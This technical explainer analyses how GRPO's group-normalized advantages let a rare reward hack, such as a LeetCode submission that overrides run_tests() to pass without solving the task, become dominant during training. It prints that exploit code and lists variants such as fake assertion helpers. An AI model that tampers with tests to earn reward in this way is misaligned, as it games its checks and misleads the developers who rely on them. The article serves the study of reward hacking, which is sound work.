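# How group-relative advantage estimation amplifies rare reward hacks in reasoning-model training

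## How group-relative training works and what counts as an exploit

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models. The model writes several answers to each training problem, a program scores them, and the update makes answers that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Developers use GRPO and closely related algorithms to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task. Because GRPO compares answers within a group, a single successful cheat can produce a strong training signal.

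### Rewards from an automatic check

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable. In the older practice of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which responses people would prefer. In *Tulu 3* (2024), Lambert and colleagues replaced the reward model with a verification function, which is an ordinary program, and called the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with a reference answer. For a programming problem, it can run the submitted code against unit tests, which check the code's outputs on chosen inputs. Any such automatic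 check is a verifier, and one complete response that the model produces during training is a rollout.

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a reasoning model on tens of thousands of mathematics, programming and logic problems with rule-based rewards, and avoided neural reward models for those tasks because they had proved susceptible to reward hacking in large training runs. A rule-based check also has gaps, because it tests only what its programmer wrote down, and a model that samples millions of responses has many chances to stumble on something the programmer forgot.

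### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), already widely used for language models, that needs fewer training resources. PPO trains a second network alongside the language model. This value model, or critic, estimates from a partial response how much reward the finished response will earn, and the estimate serves as a baseline. A passing score is much less informative on a problem the model always solves than on one it almost never solves, so PPO subtracts the expected reward to measure how much better or worse than usual the response was.

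The value model adds a lot of computation because it is typically about as large as the language model. It also has to make a good prediction at every token, even though the reward arrives only at the end. *DeepSeek-R1* notes a further difficulty with reasoning models: a long response may later revise or contradict what it said early on, so the first half is a poor guide to the final score. Shao and colleagues dropped the value model. They sample several responses to the same prompt and use the average reward as the baseline. According to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), *DeepSeek-R1* was largely responsible for making the method popular. The case for it was mostly practical, since a carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO in DeepSeek-AI's own comparison on a mathematics benchmark.

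A step starts with a batch of prompts. For each prompt the current model writes G rollouts, and these form a group. Shao and colleagues used G = 64. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version that went straight to reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning on human-written examples, DeepSeek-AI used 32 questions per step and G = 16, which makes 512 rollouts. The verifier gives rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm converts the rewards in each group into advantages:

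$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 rollouts in a group of 16 pass and score 1, and the other 12 fail and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero. When all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero, so only groups with mixed rewards contribute to the gradient.

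The update then changes the parameters to increase this objective:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+J_2+\dots+J_G}{G}\right]$$

$$J_i=\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big\}$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})},\qquad D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}-1$$

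The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts $q$ and the groups of rollouts sampled for them. Rollout $i$ is $o_i$, its contribution to the objective is $J_i$, its length in tokens is $T_i$, its $t$-th token is $o_{i,t}$, and the tokens before that are $o_{i,<t}$. The model under training is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and the frozen copy that generated the rollouts is $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. The ratio of a token's probability under $\pi_\theta$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is $\rho_{i,t}$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the model from the start of this phase of training, although DeepSeek-AI replaced it with the latest model every 400 steps. The number $\varepsilon$ sets the clip range, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty $D_{i,t}$.

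Most of this simplifies at the moment when training begins on a fresh batch. The new and old models are then identical and every ratio is 1. As Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, write it out, the push from rollout $i$ (leaving the KL penalty aside) is

$$A_i\cdot\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

The gradient of a token's log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely. GRPO multiplies this gradient by the same advantage for every token in a rollout, so it doesn't distinguish the parts of a response that earned the reward from the parts that didn't. If a program passes its tests, the tokens in the line that solved the problem and in a pointless comment above it get the same advantage.

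Clipping takes effect only after the model has changed since the rollouts were sampled. It depends on the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability at sampling. In a rollout with a positive advantage, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$. In a rollout with a negative advantage, this happens once the ratio drops below $1-\varepsilon$. Wang and colleagues point out that clipping limits the ratio but not the advantage, so even a very large advantage has its full effect on the first update after sampling. In a run like that of Shao and colleagues, with only one update per batch of rollouts, the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training drew 8,192 rollouts at a time and processed them in 16 mini-batches, so the model had changed somewhat by the later ones.

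The KL penalty is zero where the trained model and the reference model give a token the same probability, and positive otherwise. Its weight, β, varies a lot between recipes. It was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*.

Many current recipes omit parts of this. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes training with no KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation, and with uniform groups removed from the batch. The recipe omits the division because, according to the report, dividing inflates advantages on questions the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. The five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) also omit both the division and the penalty. Both recipes still compare each reward with the group's mean.

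### A coding task with a hole in its test

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) provides a concrete example of how a verifier fails. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They used GRPO with 16 prompts per step and G = 16, for 256 rollouts per step, with standard-deviation normalization and a β of 0.001. They turned off the model's reasoning mode, so this is a simplified version of reasoning-model training, but the advantage calculation is the same.

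One of the problems asks for the median of two sorted arrays. The prompt gives a few examples, names the method that the solution must define, and mentions that the evaluation will call a function named `run_tests()`. That last remark is the only hint. Nothing in the prompt suggests tampering with the function, but the environment runs the submitted code in a place where a new definition of `run_tests()` overrides the real one. A submission along these lines would therefore pass:

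```python
class Solution:
    def findMedianSortedArrays(self, nums1, nums2):
        return 0.0

def run_tests():
    pass
```

The method returns zero for every input, and the replacement test function checks nothing. This rollout is an exploit because the verifier accepts it even though it doesn't do the intended task. A genuine solution is a rollout that computes the median and that the verifier accepts. A task is hackable if its verifier accepts at least one exploit. All the training problems in this environment are hackable because they come with the same remark and the same flaw.

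The reward is 3.0 for passing all the tests plus 0.5 for code that compiles. An exploit and a genuine solution both score 3.5, code that compiles but fails scores 0.5, and code that doesn't compile scores 0. A group can therefore have mixed rewards even when nothing in it passes. With 4 passes and 12 failures that compile in a group of 16, the advantages are again 1.73 and −0.58, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the reward. Wong and colleagues deliberately avoided any bonus for cheating, such as a length penalty that would favor short answers, so any edge the exploit has over a genuine solution must come from how easy it is to produce.

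The model also exploited the loophole in ways other than a bare `pass`. Some rollouts hardcoded the answers to a few cases and checked only those. Others wrote incorrect tests that agreed with their own incorrect solution, or printed the results without comparing them to anything. Some defined a helper with a name like `assertEqual` that raised no error when the values differed. The mildest exploit ran only the elementary examples from the problem statement, which is close to what a programmer might do in good faith. Calling it an exploit is a judgment about the outcome and doesn't require a view about the model's intent.

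### Counting exploits

Wong and colleagues sort rollouts into five categories by running each submission twice, once against whatever version of `run_tests()` it defines and once against the real tests. The rewards in the table assume that the code compiles.

| Category in Wong and colleagues | Redefines `run_tests()` | Passes its own version | Passes the real tests | Reward | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
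| Reward hacking | yes | yes | no | 3.5 | exploit |
| Attempted reward hacking | yes | no | not part of the definition | 0.5 | failed attempt |
| Correct; attempted reward hacking | yes | yes | yes | 3.5 | genuine solution that also tampers |
| Correct | no | – | yes | 3.5 | genuine solution |
| Incorrect | no | – | no | 0.5 | ordinary failure |

A failed attempt to cheat gets the same reward as an ordinary failure, so the reward doesn't penalize trying. A correct answer that also tampers with the test function gets the full reward. If its advantage is positive, training makes the tokens that redefine the test function more likely, along with the tokens that solve the problem. Training can therefore strengthen the habit of tampering through answers that would have passed without it.

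The hack rate is the share of rollouts that are exploits. If 10 of the 256 rollouts in a step are exploits, 6 are failed attempts to exploit and 4 are correct answers that tamper, the hack rate is 3.9 percent. Including failed attempts raises it to 6.3 percent, and 7.8 percent of rollouts tamper in some way. Studies differ in what they count, so a hack rate means little unless the reader knows whether it includes failed attempts.

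Studies also differ on when a whole run has gone wrong. From here on, onset means the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts are exploits, unless a study sets its own threshold. Wong and colleagues instead count a model as reward hacking once exploits outnumber correct responses, or once the rate of correct responses falls below half its starting value. On hard problems, the first condition can be met long before exploits reach half of all rollouts. If 20 percent of rollouts are correct, for example, a hack rate of 21 percent is enough.

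A model might have only learned to write a function called `run_tests`. To test for this, Wong and colleagues rename the function when they evaluate the trained model, drawing from eleven alternatives such as `verify_answer` and `check_solution`. A model that still overrides the test function has learned something more general than a single function name.

In an earlier version of this environment, exploits and failed attempts at them together made up only 0.09 percent of the untrained model's rollouts, yet exploits overtook correct answers within about a hundred steps. At 256 rollouts per step, 0.09 percent is one tampering rollout every four or five steps. The untrained model solved about 20 percent of the training problems honestly, so genuine solutions were some two hundred times as common. GRPO gives a success more weight when it is rare in its group. Wang and colleagues calculate that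 in a group of 16, a lone success gets nearly four times the advantage of a success in an evenly split group. If every accepted rollout got the same weight, the early updates would almost entirely reinforce genuine solutions.

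## The advantage a lone success receives

The factor of nearly four follows from the advantage formula when every reward is either 0 or 1. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group pass and score 1, and the other $G-k$ fail and score 0. The mean reward is $k/G$. Each success lies $1-k/G$ above the mean, and each failure lies $k/G$ below it. Squaring these distances, averaging them over the group and taking the root gives the standard deviation:

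$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{k}{G}\left(1-\frac{k}{G}\right)}=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Dividing each distance by $\sigma$ gives the advantage of a success, $A_+$, and of a failure, $A_-$:

$$A_+=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad A_-=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived these weights in terms of $p$, the model's probability of passing on a given prompt. A success gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The true $p$ is unknown in training, so the sampled fraction $k/G$ replaces it. When the model rarely passes, the update mostly reinforces what worked, and when it usually passes, the update mostly penalizes what didn't, a pattern Mroueh treats as sensible. It is sensible if a pass means the model did the task, but the formula contains only $k$ and $G$, so an exploit that is the only pass in its group gets the same weight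 as a genuine solution would.

For a lone success, $k=1$, and the advantages become $\sqrt{G-1}$ for the success and $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$ for each failure.

| Group size G | Lone success | Each failure | Lone success, using the sample standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.47 |
| 16 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 3.75 |
| 64 | 7.94 | −0.13 | 7.88 |

Wang and colleagues worked out the case in the middle row. The last column applies to software that divides the summed squares by $G-1$ instead of $G$, which makes the standard deviation slightly larger and the lone success's advantage slightly smaller, at $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards in a group are equal. With Mroueh's version of the constant set to $10^{-5}$, the value for $G=16$ changes only in the fourth decimal place.

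A lone success gets the largest advantage possible in a group of its size, whatever the reward scheme. Deviations from a mean sum to zero, so if one reward lies $d$ above the mean, the other $G-1$ must lie a total of $d$ below it. The variance is smallest, at $d^2/(G-1)$, when those $G-1$ rewards are all equal. The advantage $d/\sigma$ therefore can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, and it reaches that value only when the other rewards are equal, as they are when one rollout passes and the rest fail with the same reward.

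Group size limits how rare a success can appear. If the model passes 0.1 percent of the time, Mroueh's formula with the true pass rate $p$ gives a success a weight of about 32. In a group of 16, the lowest nonzero pass rate is one in 16, so the weight is at most 3.87.

A passing rollout's weight depends on how rare passing is, which can differ a lot from how rare cheating is. If a group of 16 contains one exploit and three honest solutions, all four passes get an advantage of 1.73. With eleven honest solutions, the exploit gets only 0.58, and with none it gets the full 3.87. An equally rare exploit is therefore reinforced most strongly on the problems that are hardest for the model.

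In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how mechanically a rollout's advantage depends on the other rewards in its group. They trained on mathematics problems that the starting model had solved in all eight sampled attempts, where advantages are nearly always zero. In one variant, they added two or three imaginary zero rewards to each group before normalizing. With two zeros, the advantage of each rollout in an all-correct group rises from 0 to 0.5, although the responses are unchanged. The larger advantage adds no information about which responses are good, and its effect on the average benchmark score differed between models. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the score rose from 28.9 under ordinary GRPO to 29.2 with two zeros and 30.7 with three. For a model with 4 billion parameters, it fell from 38.7 to 32.9 with two zeros and 35.9 with three.

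### Weight per rollout and weight per group

A lone success has the largest weight of any single rollout, but its group doesn't have the largest effect on the update. GRPO averages over the $G$ rollouts in a group, so the total positive weight is

$$\frac{k}{G}\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

which is the standard deviation $\sigma$ again. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that the same number governs the group's whole update. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average gradient of log-probability over the successes, and $\bar s_-$ the same average over the failures. For the first update after sampling, and leaving the KL penalty aside, the group contributes

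$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

The group's update moves the model away from its average failed rollout and toward its average successful one, with strength $\sigma$, which is greatest when half of the rollouts pass.

| Successes in a group of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Total positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
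| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 |

A group with a lone success has about half the weight of a balanced group, so GRPO does not learn most from groups with one pass. But the lone success gets all of its group's 0.24, while eight responses in the balanced group share 0.5, or about 0.06 each.

When a group has eight successes, $\bar s_+$ averages eight gradients, and the quirks of individual responses partly cancel. A lone success is not averaged with anything, so if it redefined the test function, the gradient from the tokens that carried out that exploit enters $\bar s_+$ at full weight. Each of the fifteen failures gets an advantage of −0.26, whether the program failed one test out of fifty or all of them.

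Dividing by the standard deviation accounts for part of the effect. Without this division, the strength of a group's update would be $\sigma^2$. For $G=16$, that is 0.06 in a group with a lone success and 0.25 in a balanced group. The division raises the strength of the lone-success group's update from about a quarter of the balanced group's to about half.

Advantages in real training data are also lopsided, to varying degrees. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that advantages pooled over all groups of a task had a skewness of about 0 for physics, 0.75 for mathematics and 2.32 for instruction following. Skewness is positive when there are a few large positive values and many small negative ones, as the formula produces when fewer than half of the rollouts in a group pass. A single group of 16 rollouts with one success has a skewness of 3.6.

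### The size of the reward drops out

How many points developers award for a pass has no effect on any of these numbers. Suppose a failure scores $a$ and a pass scores $a+b$, with $b$ positive. Subtracting the mean removes $a$. Each score's distance from the mean is proportional to $b$, and so is the standard deviation, so $b$ cancels when the distance is divided by the standard deviation. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* points out that the binary formulas hold for any two-valued reward. Wang and colleagues, for instance, score rollouts +1 and −1 and get the same 3.87.

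Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, also used GRPO to train models on LeetCode problems with a test function that the model can rewrite. They used the same rewards as Wong and colleagues, 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing. Suppose all 16 programs in a group compile and only one passes. The rewards are 3.5 once and 0.5 fifteen times, with a mean of 0.6875 and a standard deviation of 0.726. The passing program's reward is 2.8125 above the mean, and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of 3.87. The advantage would be the same if passing added 300 points or 0.03. A developer therefore can't reduce the advantage an exploit receives by lowering the reward for passing.

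With a third reward value, the cancellation is only approximate, but still close. If one of the fifteen failures doesn't compile and scores 0, the pass gets an advantage of 3.82, the failures that compile get −0.21, and the one that doesn't gets −0.88.

If no program passes, and fifteen compile but fail while one doesn't compile, the broken program gets −3.87 and the others get 0.26 each. The half-point gap produces an advantage as large in magnitude as the three-point gap did. Such groups were probably uncommon in the LeetCode environment. *Steering RL Training*, an earlier account of that environment, notes that nearly all responses earned the 0.5, so a response that earned only the 0.5 usually had an advantage of zero.

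### Small differences among failures

Many training setups use a shaped reward, which adds small terms to the pass-or-fail reward, such as a penalty for length or a bonus for correct formatting. In a group with both passes and failures, the difference between passing and failing is usually much larger than these terms. When every rollout fails, the rewards differ only in these terms, and dividing by the standard deviation scales those small differences up to advantages of ordinary size.

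Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, gives an example in which the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a length penalty of up to 0.3. In a group where every answer is wrong, the rewards might run from −0.30 to −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Dividing by that standard deviation gives advantages that span roughly ±1.4. Without the division, they would span only about ±0.12, compared with about ±0.7 in a group with both right and wrong answers. The division makes a difference in length among wrong answers count as much as a difference in correctness, and the shortest wrong answer gets the largest advantage.

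Yu then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with this reward on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using five rollouts per prompt. Accuracy started at about 0.715 and, after 40 steps, averaged 0.080 over four runs. Responses had shrunk to between 3 and 18 tokens. In another four runs, Yu set the advantages to zero in every group whose answers were all right or all wrong, and accuracy reached 0.754. A single run that kept those groups but left out the division ended at 0.718.

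It might seem enough to make the length charge smaller, but a run with a maximum charge of 0.1 also collapsed, to 0.055. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, explains why with a short derivation. Let every rollout in a group fail and earn the same task reward $C$, and let rollout $i$ earn an extra $\lambda s_i$, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient of the small term. Write $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ for the mean and standard deviation of the $s_i$, and $\delta$ for the constant that prevents division by zero. Then

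$$A_i=\frac{\lambda(s_i-\bar s)}{\lambda\sigma_s+\delta}\approx\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ cancels, so reducing it has almost no effect until $\lambda\sigma_s$ is about as small as $\delta$ ($10^{-6}$ in Wang's software) or until another small term in the reward varies more than this one.

Wang tested this on language-model agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Completing a task earned agents 10 points, and they received a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the extra reward gave advantages of about 7 to 9 in magnitude, with no trend across that range. In all three runs, the agents became nearly perfect at predicting their observations but ended up completing at most 1 percent of their tasks. Removing only the division restored performance to the level of training without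 the prediction reward.

Each group here had four trajectories, and the largest possible advantage among four values is 1.5 with the sample standard deviation. Wang traced the advantages of 7 to 9 to the software, which treated each step of a trajectory as a separate sample. A group could therefore contain up to 200 rewards, which raises the maximum to about 14. The $G$ in the formula is the number of rewards that the software normalizes together, which can far exceed the number of rollouts when training involves many steps.

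Neither a short wrong answer nor a failed household task with good predictions is an exploit, because the verifier rejects both. But the same arithmetic applies to verifiers that give partial credit. Suppose a coding verifier gives a reward of 0.01 for each test passed, and one rollout in a group of 16 passes a single test by returning a constant. If the other fifteen score zero, that rollout gets an advantage of 3.87, the same as a complete solution would get in its place.

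Amplified differences don't always do damage. When Yu reversed the length term so that the longest wrong answer scored best, accuracy ended at 0.736. With a term that favored wrong answers in the expected format, it ended at 0.745. These were single runs of 40 steps, so they can't rule out slower harm. Yu tentatively suggests that a shortcut is most dangerous when it destroys the answer, as cutting a response down to a few tokens does. The effect also depends on how often all the rollouts in a group fail. In a trial with a 7-billion-parameter model that already solved 91 percent of GSM8K, at most one group in 32 failed completely, which left the length term few groups to act on.

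### Why clipping does not limit the advantage

The clipped objective shows why an outsized weight survives clipping. For a positive advantage, Mroueh simplifies it to

$$A\cdot\min(\rho,\,1+\varepsilon)$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio of new to old probability and $\varepsilon$ sets the clip range. The advantage stands outside the minimum, so it scales the objective without affecting where clipping begins. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. A token from a lone success in a group of 16 stops contributing once its ratio passes 1.2, and so does a token from a success in a balanced group. Up to that point, the gradient on the lone success's token has 3.87 times the weight.

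Clipping also doesn't limit how far the first update after sampling can move a probability. If that update takes a token's ratio from 1 to 1.5, the token's gradient becomes zero for the rest of the batch, but the clipped objective doesn't bring the ratio back down. When there are several updates per batch, a large advantage may only make the ratio reach the clipping limit sooner.

The optimizer doesn't remove the imbalance either. Adam, a standard choice for training language models, rescales each parameter's gradient, and Yu found that it largely absorbed changes in the overall scale of the loss. But Adam works on the sum of all the rollouts' contributions in a batch, where the lone success already has 3.87 times the weight of a success from a balanced group.

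## From one large advantage to a dominant behavior

An advantage of 3.87 reinforces one rollout in one update. An exploit becomes dominant only if the model keeps sampling it and the increases in its probability compound. How fast that happens depends on how often the model samples the exploit, how the optimizer scales each step, and which other rollouts in the batch earn a reward.

### A model with two outcomes

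A toy model helps to separate these effects. It is illustrative arithmetic built on the advantage formula, not a published result. Suppose every rollout is either an exploit, which scores 1, or an ordinary failure, which scores 0. The exploit has probability $p$, which is also the pass rate, and training adjusts a single parameter, the exploit's log-odds:

$$\theta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50 percent, and log-odds of −7 to about 0.09 percent. Raising $\theta$ by 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

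The gradient of log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1-p$ for an exploit and $-p$ for a failure. These differ by exactly 1, so in Bay and Yearick's formula for a group's update only the strength remains. A group with $k$ exploits pushes $\theta$ up by $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ with standard-deviation normalization, and by $\sigma^2$ with mean-centering only. Averaging over the values of $k$ that chance can produce gives the expected push on $\theta$:

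$$\text{mean-centering only:}\quad \left(1-\tfrac{1}{G}\right)p(1-p)$$

$$\text{normalized, large groups:}\quad \approx\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

$$\text{normalized, } p \text{ far below } 1/G:\quad \approx p\sqrt{G-1}$$

The last formula follows from counting groups. A fraction $Gp$ of the groups contain an exploit, nearly always exactly one, and each of these groups moves $\theta$ by $\sqrt{G-1}/G$.

| Exploit probability | Push, mean-centering only | Push, normalized | Speedup from normalization |
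|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.0008 | 0.0035 | 4.1 |
| 1% | 0.0093 | 0.037 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 0.084 | 0.26 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 0.084 | 0.26 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 0.0093 | 0.037 | 4.0 |

With $G=16$, normalization speeds up a rare exploit about 4.1 times and a behavior that succeeds half the time about 2.1 times. The rare exploit therefore gains a factor of only about 2 over the other behavior, much less than one might expect from the figure of 3.87.

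*Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the normalized result. For any model and prompt, GRPO's expected update is the gradient of the pass rate multiplied by a positive factor that depends on $p$ and $G$. For small $p$, this factor is approximately $\sqrt{G-1}/(Gp(1-p))$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The proof assumes independent rollouts and no clipping, and covers only mixed groups. In the toy model, the gradient of the pass rate is $p(1-p)$, which cancels the same term in the factor's denominator and leaves 0.24 for a group of 16. The rarity of mixed groups then reduces the average push to the values in the table.

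Other analyses start from the large-group formula. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards implicitly maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the pass rate $p$, and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) reaches an equivalent result for training on freshly sampled rollouts. This objective favors prompts on which passes are rare, since it rises by 0.20 when the pass rate goes from 0 to 1 percent but by only 0.02 when the rate goes from 50 to 51 percent. However, the analysis replaces a group's sampled mean and standard deviation with their true values, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes that this leaves out uniform groups. For rare exploits, the omission greatly overstates the push. At 0.09 percent, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 0.030, nearly nine times the push that groups of 16 deliver.

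### Waiting for the first exploits

In *Steering RL Training*, 0.09 percent of rollouts involve tampering at the start of training. At that rate, about 21 percent of 256-rollout steps and 1.4 percent of 16-rollout groups contain at least one tampering rollout. Rewarded exploits must be rarer, because the 0.09 percent includes failed attempts.

The chance that a group contains at least one success is $1-(1-p)^G$, or roughly $Gp$ when $p$ is small. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* to explain why models improve slowly on hard mathematics problems, where most groups contain no correct answer to reinforce. They call the formula optimistic because it assumes rollouts are independent, but rollouts for the same problem tend to fail in similar ways.

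An exploit's rate can also vary between prompts. Suppose the average is still 0.09 percent, but all the exploits come from 1 percent of the prompts, where the rate is 9 percent. If the rate were the same for every prompt, about 1.4 percent of groups would contain an exploit. Here only about 0.8 percent do, and some of those contain two or three exploits, each of which gets a smaller advantage than it would alone.

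The model in *Steering RL Training* found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps. At the starting rate, 80 steps would produce only about 18 tampering rollouts out of 20,480, so growth must have started from a small number of examples. (How onset varies with the starting rate is a separate, empirical matter.)

A much rarer exploit might never appear during training. At a rate of one in a million, the first example would take about 3,900 steps on average, nearly ten times the length of the coding runs by Wong and colleagues. *Linear Probes Add Little for Verifiable Reward Hacking* reports that the hacks that emerged in training were mostly lazy and obvious. The model almost never generated cleverer ones, so training had almost none to reinforce. Group-relative training favors simple exploits because it amplifies those the model already produces occasionally.

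### How growth feeds on itself

Once exploits appear, each increase in their probability $p$ speeds up the next. As exploits become more common, more groups contain one, so the average push on $\theta$ grows. A given change in $\theta$ also moves $p$ by an amount roughly proportional to $p$. Together, these effects make $p$ grow at a rate proportional to $p^2$ while the exploit is rare, which is faster than exponential growth. In the toy model with a fixed step size, each doubling of $p$ takes half as long as the one before.

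Going from 0.09 percent to half of all rollouts takes about nine doublings. If the first took 40 steps, the next would take 20, then 10, then 5, and the exploit would reach half of all rollouts shortly after step 80. The 40 is only for illustration, but however long the first doubling takes, from 0.09 to 0.18 percent, it accounts for about half of the total time. A developer who looked at the hack rate during that period would see almost no hacks. Normalization shortens the total time about fourfold at a fixed step size, because nearly all of that time passes while the exploit is rare.

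Wang, Li and colleagues show that if the size of an update and the gradients of log-probability are both bounded, the pass rate $p$ changes in one update by at most an amount proportional to the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. The result is a first-order approximation, but it explains why even a very large advantage cannot take a behavior from a fraction of a percent to dominance in one step.

Mroueh analyzes the opposite idealization, in which every iteration maximizes the KL-penalized objective completely. The new log-odds of passing then equal the reference model's log-odds plus

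$$\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where $p$ is the pass rate before the iteration. The added term is never less than $2/\beta$, or 50 when $\beta$ is 0.04, which is enough to make almost any behavior near certain at once. Actual training takes one small step, or a few, per batch, so this result describes where the objective points and says little about how long the model takes to get there.

The push on $\theta$ grows until exploits make up half of the rollouts, where $\sigma$ is greatest. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives the same peak for pass rates in general from a factor of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in the gradient's size. With groups of 16, the push at an exploit rate of 50 percent is about 140 times the push at 0.09 percent.

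### Lock-in after the takeover

Once more than half of a group's rollouts succeed, most of the pressure comes from penalizing those that fail. In a group of 15 exploits and one honest attempt that fails, the honest attempt gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{G-1}$, or −3.87, the same size as a lone success's advantage but with the opposite sign.

When every other attempt in the group is an exploit, an honest attempt that succeeds gets an advantage of zero, because all the rewards are equal. One that fails gets an advantage of −3.87. If honest attempts succeed 20 percent of the time, a lone honest attempt therefore gets an average advantage of −3.1. Because its advantage is never positive, training discourages even trying to solve the problem.

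Zhou and colleagues measured the same pattern in ordinary mathematics training, where the passing answers were correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and compared the model before training and after 240 steps. As accuracy rose, the positive advantages shrank toward zero, while failures became rarer and their advantages became more negative. The probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens also moved close to 100 percent, for correct and incorrect responses alike. A model with such high probabilities rarely samples anything different, so if it usually produces an exploit, it will produce few legitimate attempts for a later change in the reward to reinforce.

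When every group consists only of exploits, the reward produces no gradient. The exploit stays dominant without further reinforcement, and only something other than the group's rewards, such as a KL penalty, moves the model away from it.

### What the optimizer changes

These speeds all assume a fixed step size for $\theta$. Adam and AdamW instead divide each parameter's update by a running average of the size of that parameter's gradient. This removes much of the overall speedup from normalization but leaves the relative gain of about 2 over a balanced behavior.

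Adam can also strengthen rare events on its own. If a parameter has received no gradient for a long time and then gets a nonzero one from an exploit, Adam moves it by about 3.2 times the learning rate on that step, assuming the common settings of 0.9 for the momentum average and 0.999 for the average of squared gradients. The step is the same size whether the exploit's advantage was 3.87 or 0.39, because the size of the gradient cancels. Real parameters receive gradients from many kinds of rollouts, so none behaves quite like this. When other rollouts determine the average of squared gradients, the exploit's effect is again proportional to its advantage.

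Gradient-norm clipping is separate from GRPO's clip range and applies to the whole batch. When the norm of the combined gradient exceeds a limit, the software scales the entire gradient down to that limit. The step becomes smaller, but an exploit keeps its share relative to the other rollouts in the batch. If nearly every batch exceeds the limit, normalization can't increase the clipped gradient's norm, but it can still turn the gradient toward groups with few successes.

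### Does GRPO favor answers that are already common?

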